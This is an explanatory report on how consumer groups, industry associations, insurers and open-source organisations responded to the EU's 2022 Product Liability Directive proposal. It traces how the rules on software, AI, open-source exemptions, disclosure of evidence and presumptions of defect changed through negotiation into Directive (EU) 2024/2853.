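# Reactions to the EU's proposed Product Liability Directive, September 2022 to December 2023

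## What the Commission proposed, who responded and how the law was negotiated

The Product Liability Directive is the European Union's law on who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. The first version, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive), dates from 25 July 1985. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a replacement, COM(2022) 495 (the proposal). It counts software, including artificial intelligence systems, as a product and makes claims easier to prove. Consumer groups, technology companies, insurers and open-source developers pressed for changes for more than fourteen months. On 14 December 2023 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement. That agreement became Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the final directive).

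A directive is addressed to the EU's member states, and each must turn it into national law (transposition). Injured people then sue under that law in their national courts.

### How a claim worked under the 1985 directive

Under the 1985 directive's no-fault liability, a producer has to pay for the harm its defective product causes even if the producer was not careless. According to *New Product Liability Directive* (De Luca, 2023), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage.

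Suppose an electric heater catches fire and burns its owner. She has to prove that she was burned, that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the burn. "Defective" here means that the heater lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. She does not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless, as she would under ordinary fault-based law, where the evidence would usually be in the records of a company she has never dealt with.

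The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to property intended for private use, the last only above a threshold of €500. Member states may cap a producer's total liability at no less than €70 million. A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knows of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, but her claim lapses ten years after the product went on the market (the expiry period). The producer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect probably arose afterwards, or that the technical knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover (the "development risk defence").

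Software fitted this scheme badly for two reasons. The first was the definition of a product. The 1985 directive applies to "all movables", and a Commission staff document of 2018 noted that this phrase was usually read as covering only tangible goods, which left it unclear whether software was a product or a service. According to a report by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, a program on a disc or flash drive qualified as a product, but it was unclear whether the same program did as a download. Koch and colleagues, whose work De Luca summarises, thought the doubt was narrower. They held that the 1985 directive already covered physical goods with operating software installed on them, and courts had largely taken this view. There was also an argument that a product need not be tangible, since the directive covers electricity. But Koch and colleagues accepted that the law was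 unclear for stand-alone software, such as an app that someone buys separately and installs on a phone.

The other difficulty was that the 1985 directive frees a producer from liability if the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. That works for a heater, which leaves the factory once, but a program can change every few weeks. On a plain reading of the old text, a fault that arrived with an update two years after the sale "came into being afterwards", so the producer could escape liability even though it had written the update.

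### What the proposal changed

The Commission prepared the revision over several years, with an evaluation of the 1985 directive, a report from an expert group on liability and new technologies, a public consultation and an impact assessment. In October 2020, Parliament called for a regulation on civil claims against the operators of AI systems. The Commission published the proposed Product Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as a draft AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bringing fault-based claims over the use of AI.

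The proposal keeps no-fault liability and the three things that a claimant must prove. Its main changes to the 1985 directive are these:

- Software counts as a product, whether it is embedded in a device or supplied on its own, and so do AI systems; free and open-source software from outside commercial activity stays out.
- Digital manufacturing files, such as the instructions for a 3D printer, count as products, and a digital service that a product needs in order to work counts as one of its components.
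- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and as a last resort from the fulfilment company that stores and ships the goods.
- A distributor becomes liable if it fails to identify any of these businesses on request, and so does an online marketplace that an average consumer would take for the seller.
- A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability.
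- Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data serve only professional purposes.
- The €500 threshold and the option of a national cap disappear.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from things it still controls, such as updates, missing security fixes or a system that goes on learning.
- Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
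- In certain situations the court presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise.
- The expiry period rises from ten to fifteen years for injuries that are slow to show themselves.
- Member states lose their power to opt out of the development risk defence.

### The groups and their first reactions

BEUC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's national consumer associations, was the main voice for consumers in Brussels. Its member vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, argued on the same side. BEUC had called for the liability rules to be modernised because digital products were becoming more complex and opaque, and those run by AI could make decisions on their own. It welcomed the inclusion of software and data loss, but feared that the conditions attached to online marketplaces' liability would leave the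 rule with little practical effect. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, took a similar position and wanted the development risk defence removed.

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association of the digital technology industry, responded on 30 September 2022, two days after the Commission published its drafts. The association's statement, *New liability rules* (2022), called the existing framework "robust", treated its thirty-odd years in force as a sign of strength, and asked for only minor changes. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said that there was not enough evidence to justify major changes, in particular specific obligations for AI, and that very few AI lawsuits were under way.

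The small number of lawsuits is weak evidence for that conclusion. AI systems may seldom hurt anyone, or the people they hurt may not sue because they cannot prove a claim. The Commission's reasoning pointed to the second explanation, since the preamble to its proposal gives the difficulty of gathering evidence, especially about technically complex products, as a reason for the revision. DIGITALEUROPE was also responding to two drafts at once. Its complaint about separate rules for AI applies most directly to the AI Liability Directive, because the proposed Product Liability Directive covers heaters and chatbots under the same articles.

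Four other business associations appear repeatedly in the debate:

- CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large internet companies.
- DOT Europe represents online and technology companies that operate in Europe.
- BusinessEurope is the confederation of national business federations, so it speaks for manufacturers and retailers as well as for software firms.
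- AmCham EU represents American companies with business in Europe.

The business associations were wary of the proposal for different reasons. CCIA Europe opposed treating software as a product. DOT Europe focused on online marketplaces, which in its view have neither access to nor control over the goods that others sell through them. AmCham EU worried that the new presumptions would in effect reverse the burden of proof for complex products. BusinessEurope thought that existing safety law already protected people who buy online, but it fully supported the rule that shifts responsibility to whoever substantially modifies a product. This is unsurprising, since the rule relieves the original maker and BusinessEurope represents many manufacturers. VDMA, the German mechanical engineering association, could accept new rules if they targeted specific, high-risk uses of AI.

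Insurance Europe is the federation of national insurers' associations. The insurers it represents sell the policies that many companies use to pay product liability claims, so any change in the number, size or predictability of claims affects them by changing the cost of cover. They wanted to keep the existing balance between injured people and producers.

Free-software and open-source organisations, such as the Free Software Foundation Europe, represent people who publish code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on, often unpaid. A developer who gives a program away has no sales revenue to cover damages or insurance. These organisations did not oppose liability for commercial products, but they wanted it to fall on the companies that sell products containing free code rather than on the people who write it.

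### From two mandates to one text

The proposal went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council have equal power. Each institution first agrees on its own negotiating position, called a mandate. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in trilogues, and any deal they reach becomes law only after both institutions formally adopt it.

National parliaments could comment until 12 December 2022. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, praised the easier access to evidence and the lighter burden of proof. But it wanted the law to define more precisely which difficulties are "excessive" enough to entitle a claimant to help, and how secure software has to be.

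Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee and its Legal Affairs Committee handled the proposal jointly. Each had a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text and leads its negotiations. The rapporteurs were Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, and Pascal Arimont, a Belgian from the centre-right European People's Party. Their draft report of 5 April 2023 cut the proposal back in several places, including by removing data loss and the presumptions designed for highly complex products. Other members proposed many more changes. Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*, an independent record of the procedure, lists 387 committee amendments dated 4 May.

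The Council moved faster. Its working party on civil law discussed compromise texts in March and April, and member governments agreed their negotiating mandate in June 2023. The two parliamentary committees voted on 9 October. By then Parliament's text had restored two provisions that its April draft left out. One covered data loss, with a threshold of €1,000, and the other was a presumption for claimants who face excessive technical difficulty.

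The committees' report, dated 12 October (European Parliament, 2023), became the mandate once the full Parliament had confirmed the decision to negotiate. The first trilogue followed on 23 October. For that meeting, the European Parliament (2023) set out the proposal and both mandates side by side in a 113-page table, with a last column for the agreed wording. All three texts contain the same sentence stating that liability without fault "remains the sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technological production. The negotiators agreed on no-fault liability itself but still had to settle how far it should reach and how much a claimant should have to prove.

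Parliament's and the Council's changes to the preamble also reflected their priorities. Parliament added a line praising the 1985 directive as "an effective and important instrument" and a warning against disproportionate costs for very small companies and start-ups. The praise resembles DIGITALEUROPE's statement of a year earlier, but the resemblance alone does not show that the committees took it from there. The Council widened several references to "consumers" to cover all natural persons, meaning any human being harmed by a product, whether or not that person bought it.

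Negotiators reached a provisional deal at the end of the second trilogue on Thursday 14 December 2023, while Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on product liability*. Botoş called the update "long overdue". Parliament approved the agreed text on 12 March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. Parliament and the Council signed it on 23 October, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

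The final directive appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November 2024 and applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU has since corrected by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it. By the law firm's count in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

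## Software, AI and open source: what counts as a product

An injured person can rely on no-fault liability only if the thing that hurt her counts as a product. Article 4(1) of the proposal defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software.

Under Recital 12 of the preamble, which is not binding but which courts use to interpret the articles, software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Its developer is a manufacturer, and so is the provider of an AI system. Source code, the text that programmers write, is not a product because the Commission regarded it as "pure information".

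If a company sells a smart lock, the proposal covers the program inside it that moves the bolt, the phone app that opens it, and the company's server, which the app uses to check the owner's identity. The program is embedded software and the app is stand-alone software. The server provides a "related service", the proposal's term for a digital service that a product needs in order to work. Under the 1985 directive, only a claim about the embedded program had a fairly secure legal basis.

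Under Article 10(2), a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect is due to software or services it still controls. Under recital 38, the company is not liable if the owner never installs a security update it supplied. Article 6 requires courts to consider the effect of a product's continued learning when they decide whether it is defective.

### The case for leaving stand-alone software out

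In its position paper *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (14 April 2023), BusinessEurope asked legislators to narrow the directive to tangible products and the software embedded in them. If the directive still covered AI, BusinessEurope wanted no-fault liability to apply only to high-risk AI. "High-risk" is a category in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and includes systems for hiring or credit scoring and the safety components of some regulated products.

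BusinessEurope mainly argued that nobody had shown a gap in the law. It said that national liability rules, data protection law and the rules on medical devices already offered redress, and that the Commission's own impact assessment for the AI Liability Directive had found no court cases involving the problem the directive was meant to solve. It also argued that one rule for all software would be disproportionate because developers differ widely in the risks they create and the control they keep.

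DOT Europe (2023), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made a similar request in March. It accepted that the directive should cover embedded software but wanted to exclude stand-alone programs and software as a service, which customers use over the internet without installing it. It argued that developers can repair software through updates, that software is less likely than hardware to hurt anyone physically, and that EU consumer contract law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protected users.

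The point about repair supports the other side at least as well. A company that can fix a program remotely for years has far more control over its safety than a manufacturer has over a heater it has already sold, and this continuing control was the Commission's reason for extending liability past the sale. The low risk of physical injury is also a weak argument for exclusion, since a program that injures nobody produces few injury claims. Lost data is different, because software can destroy a lot of it without injuring anyone. The laws on DOT Europe's list mostly help people who bought the program or whose personal data a company misused, which leaves out a guest trapped behind a friend's smart lock. BusinessEurope would reply that she could sue under national fault-based law, but then she would have to prove that someone was careless.

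BusinessEurope also pointed out that people often download programs directly from companies outside Europe, with no importer in between, so a claimant may have nobody within reach to sue. This is a real weakness in the proposal, but excluding stand-alone software would not help the claimant, who would also lose her no-fault claim against European developers.

Neither Parliament nor the Council accepted the request. In the European Parliament's side-by-side table of October 2023, the definition of a product includes software in all three columns, with no exception for stand-alone programs. Parliament and the Council went further than the Commission by expressly naming software as a service. The Council had already done so in its first draft of 3 February 2023, before DOT Europe's and BusinessEurope's papers appeared. In Parliament, an amendment of 4 May in Parltrack's records contains nearly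 the same wording as the later mandate.

After the committee vote on 9 October, DOT Europe (2023) repeated its reservations about including stand-alone software. By November, CCIA Europe had largely turned to limiting the effects of including it. Its *Recommendations for trilogues on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023) still said that removing all stand-alone software would have been better, but concentrated on provisions in the Parliament and Council mandates that the association wanted to keep. One was Parliament's addition to recital 12, under which the risk of damage from software is proportionate to how essential the software is to the product. Another was the Council's clarification that the content of digital files, such as e-books, is information and therefore not a product.

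The final text is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its recital 13 covers software on a device, in the cloud or supplied as a service, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The directive keeps the Council's line about e-books and media files but drops Parliament's sentence about proportionate risk. CCIA Europe had asked for both, but the Council had written its line months before the association asked negotiators to keep it.

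### Updates and products that learn

Much depends on when a product is still within its manufacturer's control. Read literally, the proposal's definition of control covered a manufacturer that authorised someone else to supply a component or change the product, but not one that did so itself. Parliament's and the Council's mandates both corrected this, but they differed over manufacturers that had stopped sending updates. Parliament's recital 15a tied control after the sale to the manufacturer's decision to supply updates or let someone else supply them. Under the Council's text, it was enough that the manufacturer could supply them.

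Suppose the lock company ends support after three years and a security hole appears in the fourth. Under Parliament's wording, the company could argue that it had given up control, but under the Council's it could not if it still had the technical means to send a fix. The final directive uses the Council's version in recital 19.

Parliament had also limited liability for updates, and for missing updates, to the "reasonably expected lifespan of the product". CCIA Europe supported such a limit because a sports app and the software in a household appliance last for very different periods. The matching article of the final directive, Article 11(2), omits the limit. Recital 30 instead includes expected lifespan among the factors a court weighs when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect. A developer can therefore still argue that nobody should expect patches for a ten-year-old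 app, but it has to persuade a court.

The rule on learning systems became stricter during the negotiations. The Council added that a company that builds a product that can develop unexpected behaviour is liable for any harm the behaviour causes, and recital 32 of the final directive keeps this rule. A manufacturer cannot defend itself simply by showing that it never programmed the harmful behaviour. Under recital 40, if continuous learning or an update substantially modifies a product, the law treats the result as a new product placed on the market at that moment. DOT Europe had wanted a clear statement that no software update has this effect, but the directive exempts only updates that do not substantially modify the product.

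### The lawnmower and the credit score

Consumer groups did not object to the definition of a product. In *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), issued the day the Commission published its proposals, BEUC welcomed the inclusion of software but objected to the treatment of AI services. A consumer harmed by the operator of such a service would have to prove that the operator was at fault, which BEUC thought practically impossible with opaque systems. Ursula Pachl, its deputy director general, said that consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit scoring system discriminated against them.

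The owner of the lawnmower has to show that it was defective and that the defect ruined her shoes. She could claim even for a cheap pair, because the proposal abolished the €500 threshold. If a bank refused a woman a loan because its scoring system disadvantaged people from her neighbourhood, she would have had to bring a fault-based claim. The AI Liability Directive would have given her some help in getting information and proving her case.

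Pachl's comparison is accurate, but the difference comes from the kind of harm as well as the need to prove fault. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the refusal of a loan, so the woman has no claim under it even if the scoring system is plainly a defective product. The Council wrote this exclusion into its mandate, and recital 24 of the final directive confirms that discrimination by itself does not trigger liability. Conversely, an AI service that causes a physical injury can fall under the no-fault rules, because software supplied as a service is a product. The gap that BEUC identified is therefore widest for financial loss, discrimination, and claims against businesses that use an AI system they did not make.

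The AI Liability Directive never became law. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), dated 11 February 2025, included the plan to withdraw it. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the reason given in the annex, "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission left open whether it would make another proposal or try another approach. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

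BEUC had objected that the help for victims of AI services was too weak, and the withdrawal removed even that help. The woman who was refused a loan now depends on national liability law and other rules, such as those against discrimination. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament quoted in SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025*, complained that 27 different national systems would now decide AI liability. He is right about fault-based claims, but the final directive still sets a common rule for injuries caused by defective AI products.

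BusinessEurope proposed keeping only high-risk AI under no-fault liability, partly because the AI Liability Directive would ease the burden of proof for all AI systems. If legislators had agreed, people injured by other AI systems would have lost their no-fault claim in 2024 and the promised easier burden of proof a year later, when the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn.

### Free and open-source software

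Recital 13 of the Commission's proposal exempted free software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". The exemption did not cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data used for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Free-software groups agreed with the aim but thought the wording would not achieve it. "Commercial activity" is a broad term in EU product law, and the proposal applied it even to products supplied "free of charge". Under the Commission's guide to product rules, which BusinessEurope quoted on this point, even a non-profit organisation can be engaged in commercial activity, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. An unpaid hobbyist was probably safe, but a foundation with staff and corporate sponsors could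 not be sure.

The exemption for open-source software appeared only in the preamble. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *OSS and liability in light of the new Product Liability Directive* criticised this because recitals are not legally binding. BusinessEurope, the manufacturers' confederation, like the free-software groups, wanted the exemption to go into an article. Many commercial products contain open-source code, so the companies that sell them have an interest in its authors continuing their work.

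Mike Milinkovich, head of the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source organisation, gave a hypothetical example in the foundation's blog post *Product Liability Directive* (10 March 2023). A German company's product loses a customer's data because of a flaw in a free component. Under the proposal, the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and disclaimers in open-source licences do not protect against an injured person's claims. If the component came from Eclipse, Milinkovich concluded, the foundation and the company would be jointly liable. If it came from the Apache Software Foundation in the United States, he thought the company alone would pay, as manufacturer and importer, which would put European projects at a disadvantage.

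The American half of this reading is doubtful, because the rule on importers gives the injured person an extra defendant in Europe without releasing the foreign manufacturer, as the Council's mandate later made explicit. Apache would be harder to sue, but not exempt. Milinkovich, who invited corrections, was more plausible about Eclipse. He also argued that open-source code is more like a chemical such as sulphuric acid than a car's brakes, because its author cannot know what others will make with it. He concluded that liability should rest with whoever puts the code into a product for consumers.

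The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) reached the same conclusion in *EU* (2023), a statement of 23 March that also covered the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The FSFE wanted to replace the test of commercial activity with a rule that placed liability on companies that deploy free software and profit substantially from it, with exemptions for non-profit bodies and very small firms.

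#### From Hahn's amendments to the final text

In May 2023 Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of Parliament, proposed moving the exemption into Article 2. Her amendments, collected in Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2022/0302(COD)*, would have held manufacturers liable for open-source software they built into their products, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The amendments would have exempted public code repositories, the websites where developers share their work, from liability. She also wanted to exempt freeware, proprietary software given away at no cost.

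Parliament's mandate followed much of this design but dropped freeware from the exemption. Article 2(1a) exempted free and open-source software unless it was offered for a price or for personal data put to other uses. Recital 13a made a company liable if it built such software into its product, and recital 20 added that neither joint development nor publication in an open repository places software on the market. The FSFE had presented its position at a public hearing in Parliament, and Hahn's amendments pursue the same aim, but no document shows that the FSFE's position led to the amendments.

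The Council instead kept the exemption in the preamble. Its February draft left recital 13 as the Commission had written it. The draft of 23 May 2023 added that software supplied outside a commercial activity is "by definition not placed on the market", and that if a manufacturer later builds it into a product, that manufacturer, not the software's author, can be liable. According to a footnote, the addition was meant to clarify that the author should stay free of liability even after such integration. The footnote does not mention who had asked for this.

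Now suppose that a volunteer publishes a free library, a package of reusable code, that handles wireless messages. The lock company builds it in. A flaw in the library freezes the bolt during a kitchen fire, and a resident suffers smoke injuries. The lock company is liable under every version. The position of the library's author varies:

| Text | Where the exemption stands | What ends it | Author gives the library away | Author gives it away but sells technical support |
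|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Recital 13 | Commercial activity | Probably not liable | Unclear |
| Parliament's mandate | Article 2(1a), recitals 13a and 20 | A price, or personal data put to other uses | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| Council's mandate | Recital 13 | Commercial activity | Not liable | Unclear |
| Final directive | Article 2(2), recitals 14 and 15 | Commercial activity | Not liable | Unclear |

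The volunteer is only "probably" safe under the proposal because recital 13 did not address free code that a company builds into a product, and the proposal made component manufacturers liable. She might also have argued that she had published only source code, which is not a product. If she sells the library itself to the lock company, she loses the open-source exemption under all four texts, although Parliament's mandate had a separate exemption for small software makers that could still have protected her.

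The final directive puts the exemption in an article, as Parliament wanted, but uses the Council's test, which originally came from the Commission. Recital 14 softens the test by stating that supply by non-profit organisations is in principle not commercial, and that contributing to free software does not make it available on the market. The same applies to repositories unless they operate commercially. In *CRA & PLD* (2024), published on the day of Parliament's final vote, the FSFE welcomed a "broad exemption" that protected individual developers and non-profit work. That description is fair for volunteers, but the directive keeps the test that the FSFE had wanted to abolish, and developers who live from support contracts for free software still have to wait for courts to decide where commercial activity begins.

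### Small software makers

Parliament also wanted to protect small software companies. Article 10(1)(aa) of its mandate exempted a software manufacturer from liability if it was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market and another business was liable for the same damage. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The FSFE had asked in March for a microenterprise exemption for free software, whereas Parliament's clause covered all software.

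If a five-person firm had sold the library to the lock company, the injured resident could have claimed only from the lock company. That works well while the lock company is solvent, but if it went bankrupt, the resident could go uncompensated because they would have no claim against the firm that wrote the faulty code.

Negotiators dropped the exemption. Article 12(2) of the final directive instead covers recourse, the right of a business that has paid compensation to recover money from another liable business. A manufacturer that builds in software from a micro or small enterprise can agree by contract to waive this right. The resident can still sue either the lock company or the five-person firm, whatever the two have agreed. If she sues the lock company, the waiver means the firm does not have to reimburse it. But the lock company must agree to the waiver, and a small supplier may lack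 the bargaining power to insist on one.

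## Disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof

The Commission, Parliament and the Council all kept the 1985 rule that the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Article 8 of the proposal softens this rule through disclosure of evidence, and Article 9 through presumptions that the defendant can disprove.

Consumer organisations wanted to replace the rule. Before the proposal, BEUC's *Response to public consultation on PLD and civil liability for AI* (2022) called for shifting the burden of proof. *Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023), BEUC's position paper of 6 March, again called for rules suited to digital products. vzbv's *Necessary system update* (2022) made the most detailed case for a full reversal. It argued that if a product causes harm during intended use, the company should have to prove that the product was sound or that the defect did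 not cause the damage. Business associations replied that Article 9 already came close to such a reversal.

### Getting evidence from the manufacturer

In one of vzbv's examples of why disclosure is needed, the Smith family has a smart home system that lowers the roller shutters at set times. One day a shutter crashes down and smashes the window sill. The company responsible says somebody lowered it carelessly by hand. The system's log file could show whether this is true, but the manufacturer refuses to hand it over.

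Under Article 8 of the proposal, the Smiths would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. This could include documents that the manufacturer would have to compile from existing records, so the manufacturer could not refuse merely because nobody had yet extracted the log.

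A trade secret does not automatically block disclosure. The court weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the claimant's need for the evidence, and it can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing, or release only a redacted copy.

BusinessEurope called these provisions "entirely unacceptable". It feared "fishing expeditions", in which a claimant demands masses of documents in the hope of finding something to sue over. It also saw nothing to stop a claimant from collecting the evidence and then dropping the case. Its redraft of Article 8 would have required claimants to show why specific evidence mattered and limited disclosure to specific documents the defendant had readily at hand. It also noted that national practice varies. In Germany, for instance, a party normally has to produce only the documents that support its own case.

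Searching records costs money, and a company may pay a weak claim to avoid the expense. But the redraft would have worked badly for people like the Smiths, because a family that has never seen how the system works may not know which files exist and would struggle to name the ones it needs.

The European Parliament's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), the side-by-side table for the first trilogue, shows how Parliament's and the Council's changes to Article 8 differed. Parliament told courts to consider the need to prevent "non-specific searches" and let defendants request evidence from claimants on the same conditions. The Council put no disclosure duty on claimants and let national law determine how specific a request must be. It also replaced the court's power to order disclosure with a requirement that the defendant disclose evidence.

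Parliament also made a change that was less favourable to business. It removed "confidential information", a broader term than trade secrets, from the interests that courts had to protect. *Recommendations for a consumer-friendly product liability directive (PLD)* (2023), which the federation vzbv published on the day of the first trilogue, supported the removal because the law does not define the term. The law firm Jones Day's *Reversal of Burden of Proof* warned of serious consequences for industry.

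vzbv rejected the duty on claimants, arguing that a defendant needs evidence only to claim an exemption from liability. That is too narrow. A manufacturer that disputes the cause of a fire may need to examine the burnt device, and the claimant usually has it.

The agreed rules are in Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They combine the two mandates:

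- The defendant "is required" to disclose, as the Council wanted.
- The claimant must disclose too, but only if the defendant first presents facts and evidence showing that it needs the material to counter the claim.
- Confidential information is back among the interests that courts must consider, and courts can protect trade secrets after the proceedings as well as during them.
- A court can require a party to present evidence in an understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate.

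The final text (Council of the EU, 2024) moved Parliament's warning against unspecific searches to the preamble, where recital 42 mentions that courts should avoid such searches when they limit disclosure.

The directive gives no right to evidence before a lawsuit starts. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European legislation, had suggested such a right in its *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), because people often need information to decide whether to sue and whom. vzbv wanted something similar. The final directive leaves the matter to national law, so the Smiths' chances of seeing the log before they risk any legal costs depend on where they sue.

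### Presuming a defect or its effect

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the log as required, the court presumes that the shutter system was defective. The European Law Institute called this sanction severe but thought it would make the right to evidence effective. The final directive contains no matching presumption against a claimant who withholds evidence, and any penalty comes from national law.

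A court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. Such requirements include any legal requirement to equip a product with a means of recording its operation. Jones Day objected that a minor infringement with almost no effect on safety could trigger the presumption, especially for medicines and medical devices, which have to meet extensive requirements. The required link to the harm excludes many such cases. For example, a patient whose pacemaker battery failed could not rely on a labelling error unless the labelling requirement was meant to prevent battery failures. The company can also rebut the presumption by proving that the product was safe.

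The other ground is an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle that explodes during use. Parliament wanted to limit this ground to normal use "as intended by the manufacturer", while the Council preferred "reasonably foreseeable use". If a phone catches fire while charging under a pillow, for example, its manufacturer did not intend that use but could easily have foreseen it. vzbv supported the Council's wording, and negotiators adopted it. BusinessEurope had asked for a clear legal test of what counts as an obvious malfunction, but the final directive does not define the term.

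These grounds concern the defect. The court presumes causation once the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. For example, if a heater has faulty insulation and its owner suffers an electric shock, she does not have to trace the path of the current. Parliament would have extended the presumption to any product from the same production series as one already proven defective. This was an odd addition to a presumption about causation, since coming from a bad batch suggests that a heater is defective but not that it caused a particular injury. The final directive omits it.

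### The argument over reversal

vzbv's case rested on access to information. Companies know how their products work and can afford to investigate an accident, whereas a connected device is a "black box" for many consumers, as Ramona Pop, the federation's executive director, put it in vzbv's *Product liability Brussels must make improvements*.

Business associations intensified their campaign in October 2023, around the committee vote in Parliament. In its *Statement on the Product Liability Directive* of 5 October, AmCham EU (2023) supported many of the changes but was "deeply concerned" about a potential reversal of the burden of proof. It expected companies to settle early, without properly investigating whether the product was defective, because of the cost and risk of litigation. On the day of the vote, DOT Europe (2023) spoke of a "de-facto reversal" and asked legislators to clarify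 what technical or scientific complexity meant.

On 20 October, industry associations including BusinessEurope and Insurance Europe published a joint letter, *European industry calls for a major rethink* (2023). The signatories argued that broad exceptions based on undefined terms reversed the burden of proof in practice. They asked legislators to narrow the exceptions, specify what a claimant must prove before a court applies any presumption, and give defendants a right to evidence from claimants. Parliament's mandate already contained that right.

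For most claims, the burden of proof stays with the claimant, so "reversal" is the wrong word. The owner of an ordinary heater still has to prove that it was defective unless the manufacturer withholds evidence, the heater did not comply with a safety rule or it obviously malfunctioned. Under vzbv's proposal, the owner would have had to prove only the damage and that the heater contributed to it. The industry associations had a stronger case for calling it a reversal when the product was complex, because the outcome then depended on a single word in Article 9(4).

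### What the statistics can show

Both camps relied on figures from the Commission's studies of how the 1985 directive had worked. According to vzbv, problems with proving the defect and its link to the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims. Parliament included the same figure in recital 30 of its mandate, but added that about 60% of claims between 2000 and 2016 had succeeded. BusinessEurope also cited the success rate and said that 60 to 70% of cases had ended in an amicable settlement.

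The figures for rejected and successful claims are compatible. If they describe the same set of claims, 40% failed, and problems of proof account for 53% of those failures, or about 21% of all claims. In its paper, BusinessEurope attributed all the failures to evidence problems, which concedes more to its opponents than the figures support.

The 53% figure shows the most common obstacle, but not how many of the rejected claimants deserved to win. A claim can fail for lack of proof because the manufacturer has the evidence or because the product was not defective.

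The success rate covers only people who made a claim, so it leaves out anyone who gave up because they could not prove a defect. It is also a poor guide to software. BusinessEurope itself reported that the Commission's evaluation had found only one case in those years in which someone claimed for lost data without any material loss. That claimant lost because they could not prove a defect.

Settlements are the hardest to interpret, since both sides bargain with an eye to what would happen in court. If a claim is worth €10,000 and legal costs are ignored, a settlement of about €3,000 is reasonable when the claimant has a 30% chance of proving her case, and about €7,000 when she has a 70% chance. Both settlements count as amicable, although the burden of proof leaves the first claimant with €4,000 less than the second. The joint letter's warning that companies would feel pressure to settle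 weak claims under the new rules of proof relies on the same mechanism, which could also push consumers into bad settlements under the old rules.

BusinessEurope's stronger argument was that the evaluation had found evidence problems mainly in cases about medicines and medical devices. This finding supports targeted help for claimants over a general reversal of the burden of proof, and Article 9(4) was meant to provide such help. BusinessEurope wanted to narrow the provision further, for example by limiting it to severe damage and to products that people may expect to be particularly safe. Legislators did not adopt these limits.

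### "Likely" or "possible"

Article 9(4) of the proposal covered claimants who faced "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or a causal link because the case was technically or scientifically complex. They would have to show that the product contributed to the damage and, depending on what they found hard to prove, that it was likely to be defective or that its defect was a likely cause of the damage. In a case about an AI system, claimants would have to argue that proof was excessively difficult, but they would not have to explain how the system worked.

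The European Law Institute found it unclear whether proof had to be excessively difficult for the particular claimant or for anyone in the same position. It also found the standard of proof unclear, because "likely" suggested a probability of 51%, but the proposal required "sufficiently relevant evidence", which in most countries would mean more than that.

The Council's mandate of June 2023 kept "likely" but dropped the phrase about sufficiently relevant evidence and the separate requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage. It also covered excessive difficulties that had causes other than technical complexity. This was better for claimants than the Commission's version.

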